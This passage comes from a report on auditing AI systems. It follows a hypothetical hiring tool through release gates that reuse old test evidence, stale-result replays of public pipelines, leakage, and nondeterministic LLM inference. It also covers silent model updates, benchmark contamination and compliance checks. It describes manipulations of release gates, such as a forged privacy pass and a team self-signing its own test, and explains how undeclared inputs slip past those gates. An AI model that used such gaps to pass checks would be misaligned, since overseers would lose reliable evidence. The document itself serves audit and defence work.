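3. The new release has the same intended use, deployment setting and risk level.
4. The record covers exactly the declared inputs, and each has the same hash in the new release.
5. The result is not too old.
6. The result is a pass.

The release as a whole also needs a valid record for every check required at its risk level, and it must fall under the current policy.

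A valid record can still be wrong for the new release. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning every check if four further conditions hold:

- The declaration is sound, meaning that it includes every input that could change the result. If D* is the set of inputs that can change it and D is the declared set, then D* ⊆ D.
- Each declared input has a hash, or an explicit rule for deciding when two versions count as the same.
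- The check always gives the same result on the same inputs, or both approaches apply the same statistical rule.
- The software that approves releases, called the gate, enforces the validity conditions.

Checks without a valid record run under both approaches. For the other checks, the declared inputs are unchanged. If the declaration is sound, no other input that affects the result can have changed either, so the result is the same. With an unsound declaration, an undeclared input can change the result while the old record stays valid.

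### The input nobody declared

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a gate that enforces these rules and tested it with nine faults and manipulations. In one, someone changed a failing privacy result to a pass. In another, the model team signed off its own robustness test. The full gate blocked eight. A gate that mainly checked for signed passing results blocked three, and a gate that approved any release that had passed all its scheduled checks blocked only one.

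All three gates missed the same case. Someone changed the definition of the groups that a fairness test compared, and the test's list of inputs did not include that definition.

The same thing could happen with the hiring tool. Suppose its bias test compares applicants under 50 with those aged 50 and over. The test's declared inputs are the model and the test data, but the age boundary is in a separate settings file that nobody listed, so the gate doesn't check it. If the vendor moves the boundary to 40, the gate still accepts the old pass because the model and data hashes haven't changed, the signature is genuine and the result is recent.

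The record is genuine and accurately describes a test that the vendor has since redefined. An outside checkpoint would only show that the record is unaltered, and a second writer would confirm that the test took place.

### A replay of 714 public pipelines

To find out how common this is, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), an open-source tool for machine-learning pipelines. A pipeline is a series of stages, such as cleaning data, training a model and testing it. Developers declare each stage's inputs in a file, and DVC reruns a stage only if its definition or a declared input changes.

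In October 2026 the researchers collected public projects and, after filtering, kept 714 pipelines with 38,083 commits (saved sets of changes). They treated each stage as a check and its output as the evidence. For every commit, they worked out which stages DVC would rerun and compared the result with a separate analysis that traced the code each stage imports and the configuration files named in that code. They counted it as stale reuse if DVC would have reused a stage's output although some of that code or configuration had changed.

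Reuse avoided 83.4 per cent of stage runs, but 3.3 per cent of commits involved stale reuse (95 per cent interval 2.4 to 4.5). The stale reuse all occurred in 218 pipelines, 31 per cent of the total. In the latest version of each project, 54 per cent of the Python stages examined had at least one undeclared code input. Most of these gaps were usually harmless, because the undeclared file rarely changed on its own.

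Stale results were most common in the stages that evaluate a model. Of the evaluation results that DVC would have reused, 4.9 per cent were stale, compared with 2.8 per cent for training and 2.0 per cent for data preparation. This is bad for auditors, who rely on the evaluation results more than on anything else in the pipeline.

The researchers then examined a random sample of 40 flagged commits by hand and confirmed a real undeclared input in 36. The other four were errors by their analysis software. The change was likely to alter the output in only 14 of the 40. For example, one project had rewritten the instructions for the AI agents it was benchmarking. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as extra logging. Combining the two results, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla estimate that about 1.2 per cent of commits reused a result that had plausibly changed. This figure is more useful to an auditor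 than 3.3 per cent, though it rests on a small sample.

They also tried to rerun some flagged stages before and after the change. Only three of the 40 attempts gave usable comparisons, and the output had changed in one of those three. The attempts mostly showed that public pipelines can seldom be run from their declared inputs.

The most telling case is the Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois, which publishes the pipeline it uses to value homes for tax. Until August 2024, its pipeline file did not declare the scripts that the stages ran. In January 2024 someone corrected a line in the evaluation script, which calculates how uniform and fair the valuations are. Because the script was undeclared, DVC would have kept the statistics from before the correction. In the replay, stale reuse occurred in 83 of the 264 commits before the office declared its scripts, and in none of the 141 afterwards.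 This doesn't establish that the office ever published an outdated figure, since staff could have forced a full rerun. The maintainers made the same repair that the researchers recommend, which gives the analysis some independent support.

### What automatic declarations repair

The fix is to have software trace each stage's inputs instead of relying on people to remember them. The software can read a stage's script, list the project files it imports, then list the files those import, and so on. The table compares this with other rules for deciding what to rerun. "Environment files" specify the software packages a pipeline uses, since a new version of a package can also change a result.

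| What triggers a rerun | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale reuse (code and configuration) | Commits with stale reuse (environment files included) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared inputs | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Declared inputs and imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Declared inputs, imported code and environment files | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Declared inputs, plus a full rerun if an undeclared file changes | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

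Adding imported code removes most of the stale reuse for under two percentage points of extra work. Adding environment files takes more work but still avoids nearly three quarters of the runs.

The true figure is probably higher than 0.4 per cent, though. The researchers measured each rule against their own list of true inputs, which they had built partly by tracing imports. Neither the rule nor the list includes code that a program chooses while running, or data stored outside the project. The table does reliably show that many missing inputs were of a kind that software can find.

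Spot checks are a weaker substitute. If a team reruns a random 10 per cent of the results it would otherwise reuse, an undeclared input that affects ten releases has about a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of going undetected. In the replay, spot checks at that rate removed at most 22 per cent of the stale commits when developers declared only the input they had just discovered, because new undeclared files kept appearing. Switching to automatic declarations after the first discovery removed up to 55 per cent, and using them from the start removed 87 per cent. Spot checks are therefore better for warning a team that its declarations are unreliable than for fixing them one at a time.

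### Do public projects resemble industry?

The 3.3 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate for a company's release process. Many public DVC projects are coursework or personal experiments, and only 22 of the 714 had five or more stars on GitHub, a rough sign of outside interest. Stale reuse affected 3.0 per cent of commits in those 22, but the interval runs from 0.6 to 10.3 per cent. The figure also describes commits, and developers make many of those before a release. A company might rerun every test just before launch.

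Mukhopadhyay and Nalla accept that industrial teams may declare inputs more carefully or less. A company with dedicated engineers has more to lose from a bad result, but its pipelines are probably larger and involve more people. The study's logic still applies, because a gate that compares only declared inputs will miss an undeclared one in any organisation. An auditor who receives a signed bias test from the hiring tool's vendor should therefore ask how the vendor compiled the list of inputs. "Our engineers maintain it" is a much weaker answer than "our build software traces it, and we rerun everything before a release".

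### Automatic compliance checks

Several recent tools turn legal or company rules into tests that software can run, often called compliance as code. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla describe two from 2026. Audit-as-Code checks a bundle of evidence before software goes live, with stricter decisions for riskier systems. Governance-as-Code turns AI Act duties into 43 machine-checkable criteria, which its developers tried on two company deployments. Such tools apply the same rule every time and can run after every change, which no human auditor could do. But according to Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, neither tool defines when an old result may be used in place of a new one, so an outdated bias test might satisfy a rule that requires a passing one.

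Other tools start from what people write. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built at the travel-technology company Amadeus that reads a company's answers to a compliance questionnaire and identifies gaps under the AI Act. It applies fixed rules first and uses a language model for ambiguous answers. It was tested on 41 answers about nine AI systems, in which two experts had marked 37 gaps. The tool found about 32 of these gaps (86.5 per cent) and raised about eight false alarms, so 80 per cent of the gaps it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages and is 1 at best, was 0.831, against 0.533 for a general language model given a few examples. The result is promising, though the test was very small, and the tool could save a compliance officer a lot of reading.

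One of the tool's rules compares the stated retention period for logs with the AI Act's six-month minimum, and it made no mistakes on that gap. But the rule relies on the company's own answer, so if the hiring tool's vendor writes "twelve months" while its server deletes logs after 30 days, the rule will find no gap. Driouich and colleagues warn of "over-reliance and false assurance" and want qualified people to review the output.

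AI can also help collect documents. For six companies in the transparency index, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for public disclosures alongside their own team. On average, the agent found information that the team had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that the team had found for eight. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts still had to check its work. This is a good use of automation because the task was to find what companies had published, which can be checked against the documents.

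### Comparing the document with the running system

A rule is far more useful when its input comes from the system instead of a form. To check log retention, software could read the server's deletion setting and look up the oldest surviving entry. To check the technical file, an auditor could compare the hash of the model on the live server with the hash in the test report, and the current cut-off with the documented one. These comparisons depend on the vendor showing the auditor the real server, and they cover only the settings someone thought to compare.

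Some discrepancies between the documentation and the system in use come out only in interviews. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside assessors interview people including managers, developers, users and those affected by the system, and also analyse the data, models and test results. For the hiring tool, a recruiter might mention that the review screen has been broken since February and that the team approves rejections from a spreadsheet. The technical file would still describe the screen, and a hash of the model would still match. Kim and colleagues tried their process on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They regard the results as early evidence, and two trials are too few to show how often interviews reveal something the documents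 do not.

If the live model matches the file when the auditor visits in April, that is good evidence about the system in April. Establishing which configuration produced the scores from March still requires change records, as does any claim about a past configuration.

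## What do reproducibility and leakage controls show in model testing?

The technical file for the hiring tool may describe the live version exactly and still contain a wrong test result. Machine-learning researchers guard against this mainly by rerunning the test to see whether they get the same figure and by looking for leakage, such as interview notes left in the test data. A test can easily pass one check and fail the other.

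### Fixing data, code, seeds and environment

An exact rerun requires the original data and code, the same software environment, and the same random seeds, which are the numbers that start a program's random choices. A different seed might put different applicants in the test set.

When all four are fixed, older kinds of model usually give identical results, but large language models often don't. Suppose version 3 of the hiring tool uses a language model to score each application. The vendor could submit the same CV twice in an hour and get scores of 41 and 38, which are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

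### Why the same prompt can give different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

It then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. T is the temperature. A low temperature favours the top-scoring token, and at zero the software always picks that token. Many people therefore expect temperature zero to give the same answer every time.

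A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from September 2025, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

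The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down both times. But 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. Such differences are usually too small to matter in a language model, except when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer can be completely different.

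The order of additions changes because servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the code on the graphics processors (GPUs) splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. An applicant's score can therefore depend on how busy the server was. Thinking Machines Lab considers varying batch sizes the main cause of such differences, while the more popular explanation is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *DiFR* (2025) points out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, other requests in the batch can also affect which sub-networks process a token.

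Different hardware also changes results. Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 setups that differed in the type and number of GPUs and in batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. That test has only 30 questions, so each is worth more than three points. On a 500-question test, the standard deviation was 1.04 points. With 32-bit numbers, the variation nearly disappeared on both tests.

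A hosted model can also change without notice. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve their models. They recorded the probabilities of the first token of each reply and looked for sudden shifts. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, where users might expect more stability. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware. It also works only on endpoints that return these probabilities, which made up 23 per cent of those reachable through one large gateway.

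Fixing the seed does not help with such changes. It reduces random variation within one version of a model but does not guarantee that the provider keeps serving that version, as Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates*. DeepSeek's release notes, for instance, list ten releases under the single name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. All nine model developers they studied offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety tests. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, so the technical obstacles can be overcome, though an auditor would still have to trust the host to run the version the hash identifies.

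### Making language models repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by writing GPU code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The first version of the code took 55 seconds for a job that normally took 26, and an improved version took 42.

Within the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this idea for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. vLLM, a rival program, has a similar mode, which its *Batch Invariance* page labels as beta.

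Producing repeatable answers is still slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for a repeatable answer can force every other request in its batch through the slower code, which in one test cut output by 56 per cent. This may be why companies mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) traces most of the delay to matrix multiplication and attention, and proposes padding batches so that the faster standard code can still give repeatable results.

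Existing deterministic modes also do not always produce identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) count inference as deterministic only if the scores for every output token match to the last bit when the model, setup, prompt and sampling state are the same. They varied how the server processed requests, for example by changing the batch or splitting a long prompt into different chunks. With a Llama model, the scores from vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. With a Gemma model, all four production configurations they tested had mismatches in every category. One vLLM configuration matched in 193 of 296 comparisons when the batch changed, and in none of 90 when the chunks changed.

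The paper's own system, Vosti, produced matching results in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and a machine-checked proof covers its scheduling software and GPU code. Vosti is slower than the standard modes of vLLM and SGLang. The guarantee applies to one fixed setup, so an auditor with a different type of GPU might still get different numbers.

An auditor could ask the vendor to turn on a deterministic mode for the test, but the tested configuration would then differ slightly from the one used for applicants. Qin and colleagues also note that a deterministic system can still produce outputs other than those the model should give.

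### Comparing two runs that don't match

When a test can't be repeated exactly, the auditor needs to know whether two results differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the vendor tested the hiring tool on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters had shortlisted, and the tool passed 910. The auditor reruns the test on the same people, and the tool passes 892.

The auditor could treat the two runs as separate groups of people. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.910 × 0.090/1,000 + 0.892 × 0.108/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The difference is 1.8 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.8 to 4.4. Because the interval includes zero, the auditor might conclude that nothing had changed.

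But both runs used the same applicants, so it is better to compare them person by person:

| | Passed in the rerun | Failed in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the first run | 880 | 30 |
| Failed in the first run | 12 | 78 |

Only the 42 people whose result changed are informative. If random variation alone were responsible, each would be equally likely to change in either direction, so the auditor would expect about 21 to go from pass to fail and 21 from fail to pass. A split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen only about 0.8 per cent of the time, so the rerun's lower result is probably not due to random variation alone. The standard error is now √(42 − 18²/1,000)/1,000, or about 0.65 points, and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.1 points.

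The calculation does not identify the reason, which could be a new model version or a different GPU. It also relies on the assumption that each person's result changes independently, which is doubtful if one hardware change affected many scores at once. Repeated runs help with this. Suppose the auditor runs the test four times before a software update and four times after it, on the same hardware, and all four later scores are lower than all four earlier ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four highest scores in one group and the four lowest in the other. Chance alone would produce such a split, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time (2/70). This is a permutation test, which Chauvin and colleagues use to compare two sets of replies. Yuan and colleagues also advise running a model several times and reporting error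 bars, with more runs if the test is small.

Neither run is enough to confirm or refute the vendor's claim that the tool passes at least 90 per cent of such applicants. If these 1,000 people are a random sample of the applicants whom recruiters would shortlist, the 95 per cent interval is 89.2 to 92.8 per cent for the first run and 87.3 to 91.1 per cent for the rerun. Both intervals include 90 per cent, so the vendor needs to run a larger test or make a more modest claim.

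### Eight kinds of leakage

The calculations above assume that the test was sound. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort the leakage that can spoil a test into eight types in three groups. The table applies these types to the hiring tool.

| Group | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not kept apart | No test set | The vendor tests the tool on the applications it trained on |
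| | Joint preparation of the data | It fills in missing salaries with an average taken over all applications, including the test ones |
| | Joint choice of features | It uses all the applications to find which CV details best predict shortlisting, then tests on some of them |
| | Duplicates | The same CV is in both the training and the test data |
| Features the model should not have | Illegitimate features | The data include recruiters' notes from interviews that took place after the decision |
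| Test data that do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | The tool trains on applications from 2025 and "predicts" decisions from 2024 |
| | Related cases | Different applications from the same person are in both sets |
| | Sampling bias | The vendor leaves out borderline applicants, who are the hardest to judge |

An auditor who has the code and data can often find errors in the first group by following what the program does. Recognizing illegitimate features takes knowledge of the subject. One study used patients' blood-pressure drugs to predict whether they had high blood pressure, and an auditor has to know what the drugs are for to see the problem.

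Whether test data has the third kind of leakage depends on what the vendor claims. If the tool trains and tests on different applications from the same people, the result may be sound for repeat applicants but probably overstates performance on new ones. Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage because it also leads to overestimates of performance, though some researchers would call it a separate problem.

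They collected 22 earlier reviews that had found such errors in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. All 22 had found leakage. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had problems.

These counts show that leakage is widespread, but not how often it occurs overall, because Kapoor and Narayanan searched for reviews that reported errors. They regard the count as a lower bound. Most of the reviewers read only the papers, and some mistakes are visible only in the code.

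### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined research on civil war prediction in detail. Political scientists had long used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to study civil wars. Several later papers reported that complex machine-learning models predicted the outbreak of war far better.

Kapoor and Narayanan started with 124 papers and selected the 12 that predicted civil war, used separate training and test data, and shared all their code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed a clear advantage for complex models. One filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two reused a dataset with filled-in values in a way that leaked test information into training. The fourth included stand-ins for the outcome among its predictors.

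Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the four cases. In the fourth, the complex models' advantage in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen instance of war above a randomly chosen instance of peace.

All four papers had appeared in leading journals, and according to the Princeton University page, nobody could have found the errors just by reading the papers. Finding them required the code and data. This is the best argument for making computational reproducibility an audit requirement, since a second analyst who can run the test can also inspect it. But rerunning the code without inspecting it would have confirmed the published figures, errors included. The Princeton page therefore rejects computational reproducibility as a complete standard, because a result from code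 with a bug would still count as reproducible.

Nine of the 12 papers also compared models without any measure of uncertainty. One of them reported an AUC of 0.85 from test data with only 11 outbreaks of war. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 per cent interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that figure, so the model's lead over the four other models could easily have been chance.

To help prevent leakage, researchers can fill in a proposed "model info sheet" with 21 questions, in which they argue that the training and test data were separate, each feature was legitimate and the test data match the claim. The sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers if the researchers had filled it in honestly and correctly. Readers need the code and data to check the answers.

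### When the test is in the training data

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many tests and their answers are also available. Test material can therefore get into the training data, a form of leakage called contamination. Contamination is hard to rule out because companies disclose little about what they train on.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that every major language model they had tried, open or proprietary, had detailed knowledge of standard test datasets from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Most of these researchers work at Kaggle, so they know the datasets well. Their observation is good evidence that the models had been exposed to the datasets, but they don't measure how much this raised any model's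 score.

Older evidence is more reassuring about a related worry, that thousands of researchers reusing one public test would gradually tune their models to it. Sculley and colleagues cite work in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and found that the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. But the finding concerned the models' order rather than their exact scores, and those models had not trained on the test images, as a language model may have done with a published exam.

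A more direct check is to publish only part of a test and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. The FACTS Grounding benchmark releases half of its questions and keeps the rest private. If a model does much better on the public half, it may have trained on those questions. The comparison works only if the halves are equally difficult, and it cannot detect leakage if both have leaked.

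### A perfect rerun of a flawed score

CatchBench is a set of tests for methods that look for problems in AI agents. One test checks whether an agent's configuration gives it more capabilities than its task needs, such as permission to send email when it only has to read files. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,187 configurations from six sources for this test. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and a partly different team reran the test with every software version fixed. The rerun took about a second, made no calls to a language model, and reproduced the full output byte for byte.

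The output included an F1 score of 0.654 out of a possible 1, over all the configurations, for a detector that combines five simple rules. The table breaks this score down by source and compares it with a trivial method that flags every capability as excessive.

| Source | Five rules | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| crewai | 0.448 | 0.388 |
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| mcp | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| injecagent | 0.961 | 0.750 |
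| sweagent | 0.570 | 0.574 |
| synthetic | 0.842 | 0.763 |
| All sources | 0.654 | 0.601 |

A buyer who saw only the score of 0.654 would not know that, on two of the sources, the rules do slightly worse than flagging everything. Even the score of 0.961 is hard to interpret, because the capability that the task needs always comes first in the injecagent lists. Zhao and colleagues tried a rule that uses only this order, and it found all 510 excess capabilities in that source with no false alarms, for a score of 1. A high score on injecagent is therefore weak evidence that a method can recognise excessive permissions.

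For three of the sources, two language models had to agree that a capability was excessive before it was labelled that way, so either model would automatically catch every excess capability if it took the test. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the five rules with a separate model. It scored 0.048 higher than the rules on the same configurations, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.021 to 0.074, so it is probably better on this data.

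An identical rerun is still useful because it rules out copying errors and undisclosed changes to the software. The published data also let anyone examine the shortcut. But the rerun reproduced the inflated injecagent score along with the others, and none of these figures measures how well the rules would work on a new customer's agents. Measuring that would require a replication using the customer's own configurations, with labels from people who did not build the detector.

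### Openness against secrecy

Anyone can rerun CatchBench because its data are public, but future models can also train on those data. Sculley and colleagues argue that this conflict between reproducibility and preventing leakage is unavoidable for generative AI. Their rule of thumb is to treat a test as leaked as soon as someone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. They recommend that testers who have to choose give up exact reproducibility to keep the test uncontaminated.

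The usual compromises all have drawbacks. Some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, keep their questions private, but outsiders can't rerun the test, and testers still have to send the questions to the company that runs the model and trust it not to store them. LiveBench adds new questions frequently and releases older ones, which is expensive and makes scores from different months harder to compare. In LM Arena, members of the public enter their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers. This constantly supplies new questions, but the voters may not be typical users and can't judge highly specialised work.

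Sculley and colleagues prefer competitions in which many teams face the same fresh, hidden test at once. In CAFA 5, a protein competition, more than 1,600 teams predicted the functions of proteins before laboratories had determined them. The organisers then waited months for the answers, so nobody could have leaked them beforehand. The Konwinski Prize, for models that fix software faults, freezes the entries and tests them on faults that people report over the following three months. Competitors can also submit their models to run on a server with no network connection.

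The auditor of the hiring tool could use this design. The vendor would freeze version 3 and use it to score next month's applications, and recruiters would judge the same applicants without seeing the scores. The training data could not contain those judgements. But by the time the auditor had the results, the vendor might have released version 4. The recruiters' judgements could still be biased.

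Even competitions can leak information about the correct answers. In one Kaggle contest to find signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer, so the timestamps revealed it. They had also added artificial signals at a lower numerical precision than the background, which left another detectable trace. Sculley and colleagues reply that thousands of competitors find such faults quickly. Their employer runs competitions, so they have an obvious interest in the conclusion, but they also discuss objections, including that a deadline may exclude good late entries and that companies may learn more from a model's performance in actual use.

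When a test uses new questions each time, each result describes only one moment. Others can repeat the procedure but not with the same questions, so the statistics for comparing runs matter even more. For most audits, it seems sensible to keep the current test hidden and publish it, with the code and individual scores, once it is out of use.

### Tying each control to a claim

In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) inspected nine released security systems that look for attacks in records of which programs touched which files. They ran four of the nine.

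Moon and colleagues reproduced a precision of 0.938 for the detector ThreaTrace. Precision is normally the share of alarms that are correct, but only seven of ThreaTrace's 994 alarms were for items that the test data labelled as part of an attack, a precision of 0.007. The higher figure came from a scoring rule that also gave credit for attack items near an alarm. The arithmetic was right, but the result did not measure the accuracy of the alarms that a security analyst would have to investigate.

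They also found four systems whose developers had used the test's own answers to choose a threshold or a version of the model. When they used the last saved version of two of these systems instead, detection scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on average. The better of the two systems on each dataset stayed ahead, so the original scores correctly showed which one was better but not how well it performed.

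From this they derived six reporting rules called STRICT, each of which protects a particular kind of claim:

| Rule | What the tester must do | Claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict labels | Count an alarm as correct only if the flagged item carries the attack label | Most alarms are correct |
| Top-B budgets | Report results for a number of alerts (B) fixed in advance | An analyst who checks the top 100 items will find the attacks |
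| Replicated members | Train the model several times and report the spread | The method usually performs this well |
| Independent selection | Choose versions and thresholds without the test answers | The score is a fair estimate |
| Chronological splits | Train on earlier data and test on later data | The system could have caught the attack at the time |
| Transparent scores | Release the individual scores and settings | The published figure follows from the results |

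The rules do not add up to a total score. If a developer used the test answers to choose a model, its score is not independent of the test, even if the developer met the other five rules. But a system that breaks the chronological rule may still be good at ranking suspicious items after the event. Testers mark each rule as satisfied, violated, partial, not established or not applicable, so missing documentation does not automatically count as a violation. Moon and colleagues rate their own study as only partly meeting three of the six rules.

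STRICT covers one type of security software and does not establish whether the attack labels are right. The principle is easy to apply elsewhere in model testing, though claims about an organisation or the law raise further difficulties. If the hiring tool's vendor trained 40 versions and kept the one with the best test score, the auditor should not accept 91 per cent as a fair estimate and should ask for a test on applicants whose data was not used to choose the version. The vendor's list of the 40 scores could still be accurate.

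## Do these controls carry over to claims about compliance?

Researchers use hidden test data, repeated runs and similar controls to make test scores trustworthy. These controls carry over well to an auditor's methods. They help much less in deciding whether a company complied, because that depends on what people did and what the law means. For example, a regulator may want to know whether an employer told applicants about its hiring tool.

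### The case for borrowing from science

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, want policymakers to demand three practices from AI researchers. The first is preregistration, in which researchers publish a hypothesis and the experiment that will test it before running it, so that nobody can pass off a later explanation as a prediction. The second is adequate statistical power, meaning a high enough chance of detecting a real effect, which depends largely on sample size. The third is publishing negative results, so that policymakers learn which methods failed.

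Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams fear that AI policy will rest on unreliable findings, and they draw their warnings from other sciences. In 2010 the economics paper "Growth in a Time of Debt" linked high debt to slow growth, and supporters of austerity in Europe used it as evidence. Researchers who tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors, and their corrected analysis showed no common pattern across countries. In cancer biology, a project that set out to repeat 193 experiments could repeat only 50, and the effects were on average 85 per cent smaller than the originals. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams use "reproducibility" to mean that an independent team reaches the same findings with its own materials and a changed method or dataset, which is much closer to replication than to rerunning someone's code.

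Brundage and colleagues want similar controls in audits. Auditors would preregister their test protocols and document their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning well enough for another auditor to verify the results. An oversight body could have a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access, and could measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also draws on psychology, economics and biology for ways to make model evaluations more valid and reproducible.

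Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams write about research that informs policy, such as a study that a regulator uses to set a pass mark for hiring tools. Brundage and colleagues write about how to conduct an audit. Neither paper says that a repeatable result proves compliance.

### Nobody can rerun last March

A scientist who doubts an experiment can run it again. Likewise, if the employer still has version 2.3 of its hiring tool and application 4471, an auditor can recompute the score of 38. But the auditor can't repeat the events of last March to find out whether a recruiter reviewed that application before the rejection letter went out.

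Financial auditors have always had this problem, and one of their methods, which the PCAOB calls reperformance, comes fairly close to replication. The auditor independently carries out a procedure that the company's staff originally performed. The PCAOB treats recalculation, which only checks the arithmetic, as a separate procedure. For the hiring tool, outside recruiters could review old applications without seeing what the company's recruiters had decided.

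Suppose the outside recruiters review 150 rejected applications that scored under 40 and would overturn 12 of the rejections, while the company's own recruiters upheld all 150. The company's recruiters may apply a stricter standard, or they may have clicked "reviewed" without reading anything. Reperformance can therefore uncover reviews that were logged but never done. It is less useful when the outside recruiters agree with every rejection, because their agreement is evidence that the rejections were reasonable, but not that anyone reviewed them in March.

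The auditor could also watch recruiters at work in April. The PCAOB warns that observation gives evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched.

### Legal terms have no answer key

Whether human oversight is "appropriate" has no agreed answer for an auditor to check against, unlike a question on a mathematics test. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) measured how far legal experts agree about such terms. A language model wrote 120 extracts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems, each dealing with one article of the EU AI Act. The researchers steered the model towards violating the article in two thirds of the extracts. Three experts from a team of six then rated each extract from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

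Agreement among the three experts was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. For one credit-scoring system, the experts gave scores of 1, 5 and 5. They all read the same text, so they disagreed mainly about how the law applied. In a real audit, they might also disagree about the facts.

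Researchers who need a single right answer often use the median rating. *PASTA* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI documentation against several laws, uses the median of three legal experts' ratings as its "ground truth". Marino and colleagues use the median to score language models. For the credit-scoring system the median is 5, which doesn't show that one expert thought the system very unlikely to comply.

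Much of the disagreement, however, came from two raters with opposite leanings, one harsh and one lenient. Without them, agreement rises to 0.786, although Marino and colleagues kept all the ratings. Training or clearer guidance might reduce such differences. Language models can also apply one reading of the law to every case, and some give scores close to the experts'. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was within one point of the experts' median on 113 of the 120 extracts. Many duties, such as keeping logs for six months, also need little interpretation.

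This is enough to make automated checks useful for finding likely problems. But a model that matches the median predicts what three experts would say, and a court can disagree with all of them.

### What financial auditors do instead of replication

Financial auditors mostly test samples, reperform some procedures and tolerate errors too small to be material, rather than trying to replicate a company's whole year. Even so, sampling and materiality have a lot in common with a well-designed experiment, because the auditor decides how large an error would matter and then picks a sample big enough to detect it.

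PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines audit sampling as applying a procedure to only some of the items to judge the whole. Under an earlier wording of the standard, the sample size depended on the failure rate the auditor could tolerate, the likely failure rate, and the acceptable risk of trusting a control too much.

Suppose the auditor can tolerate missing reviews for up to 5 per cent of rejections and accepts a 5 per cent risk of being wrong. If 5 per cent of rejections had no review, the chance that 59 randomly chosen rejections would all have reviews is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. A sample of 59 with no missing reviews is therefore enough. To allow for one missing review, the auditor needs a sample of 93.

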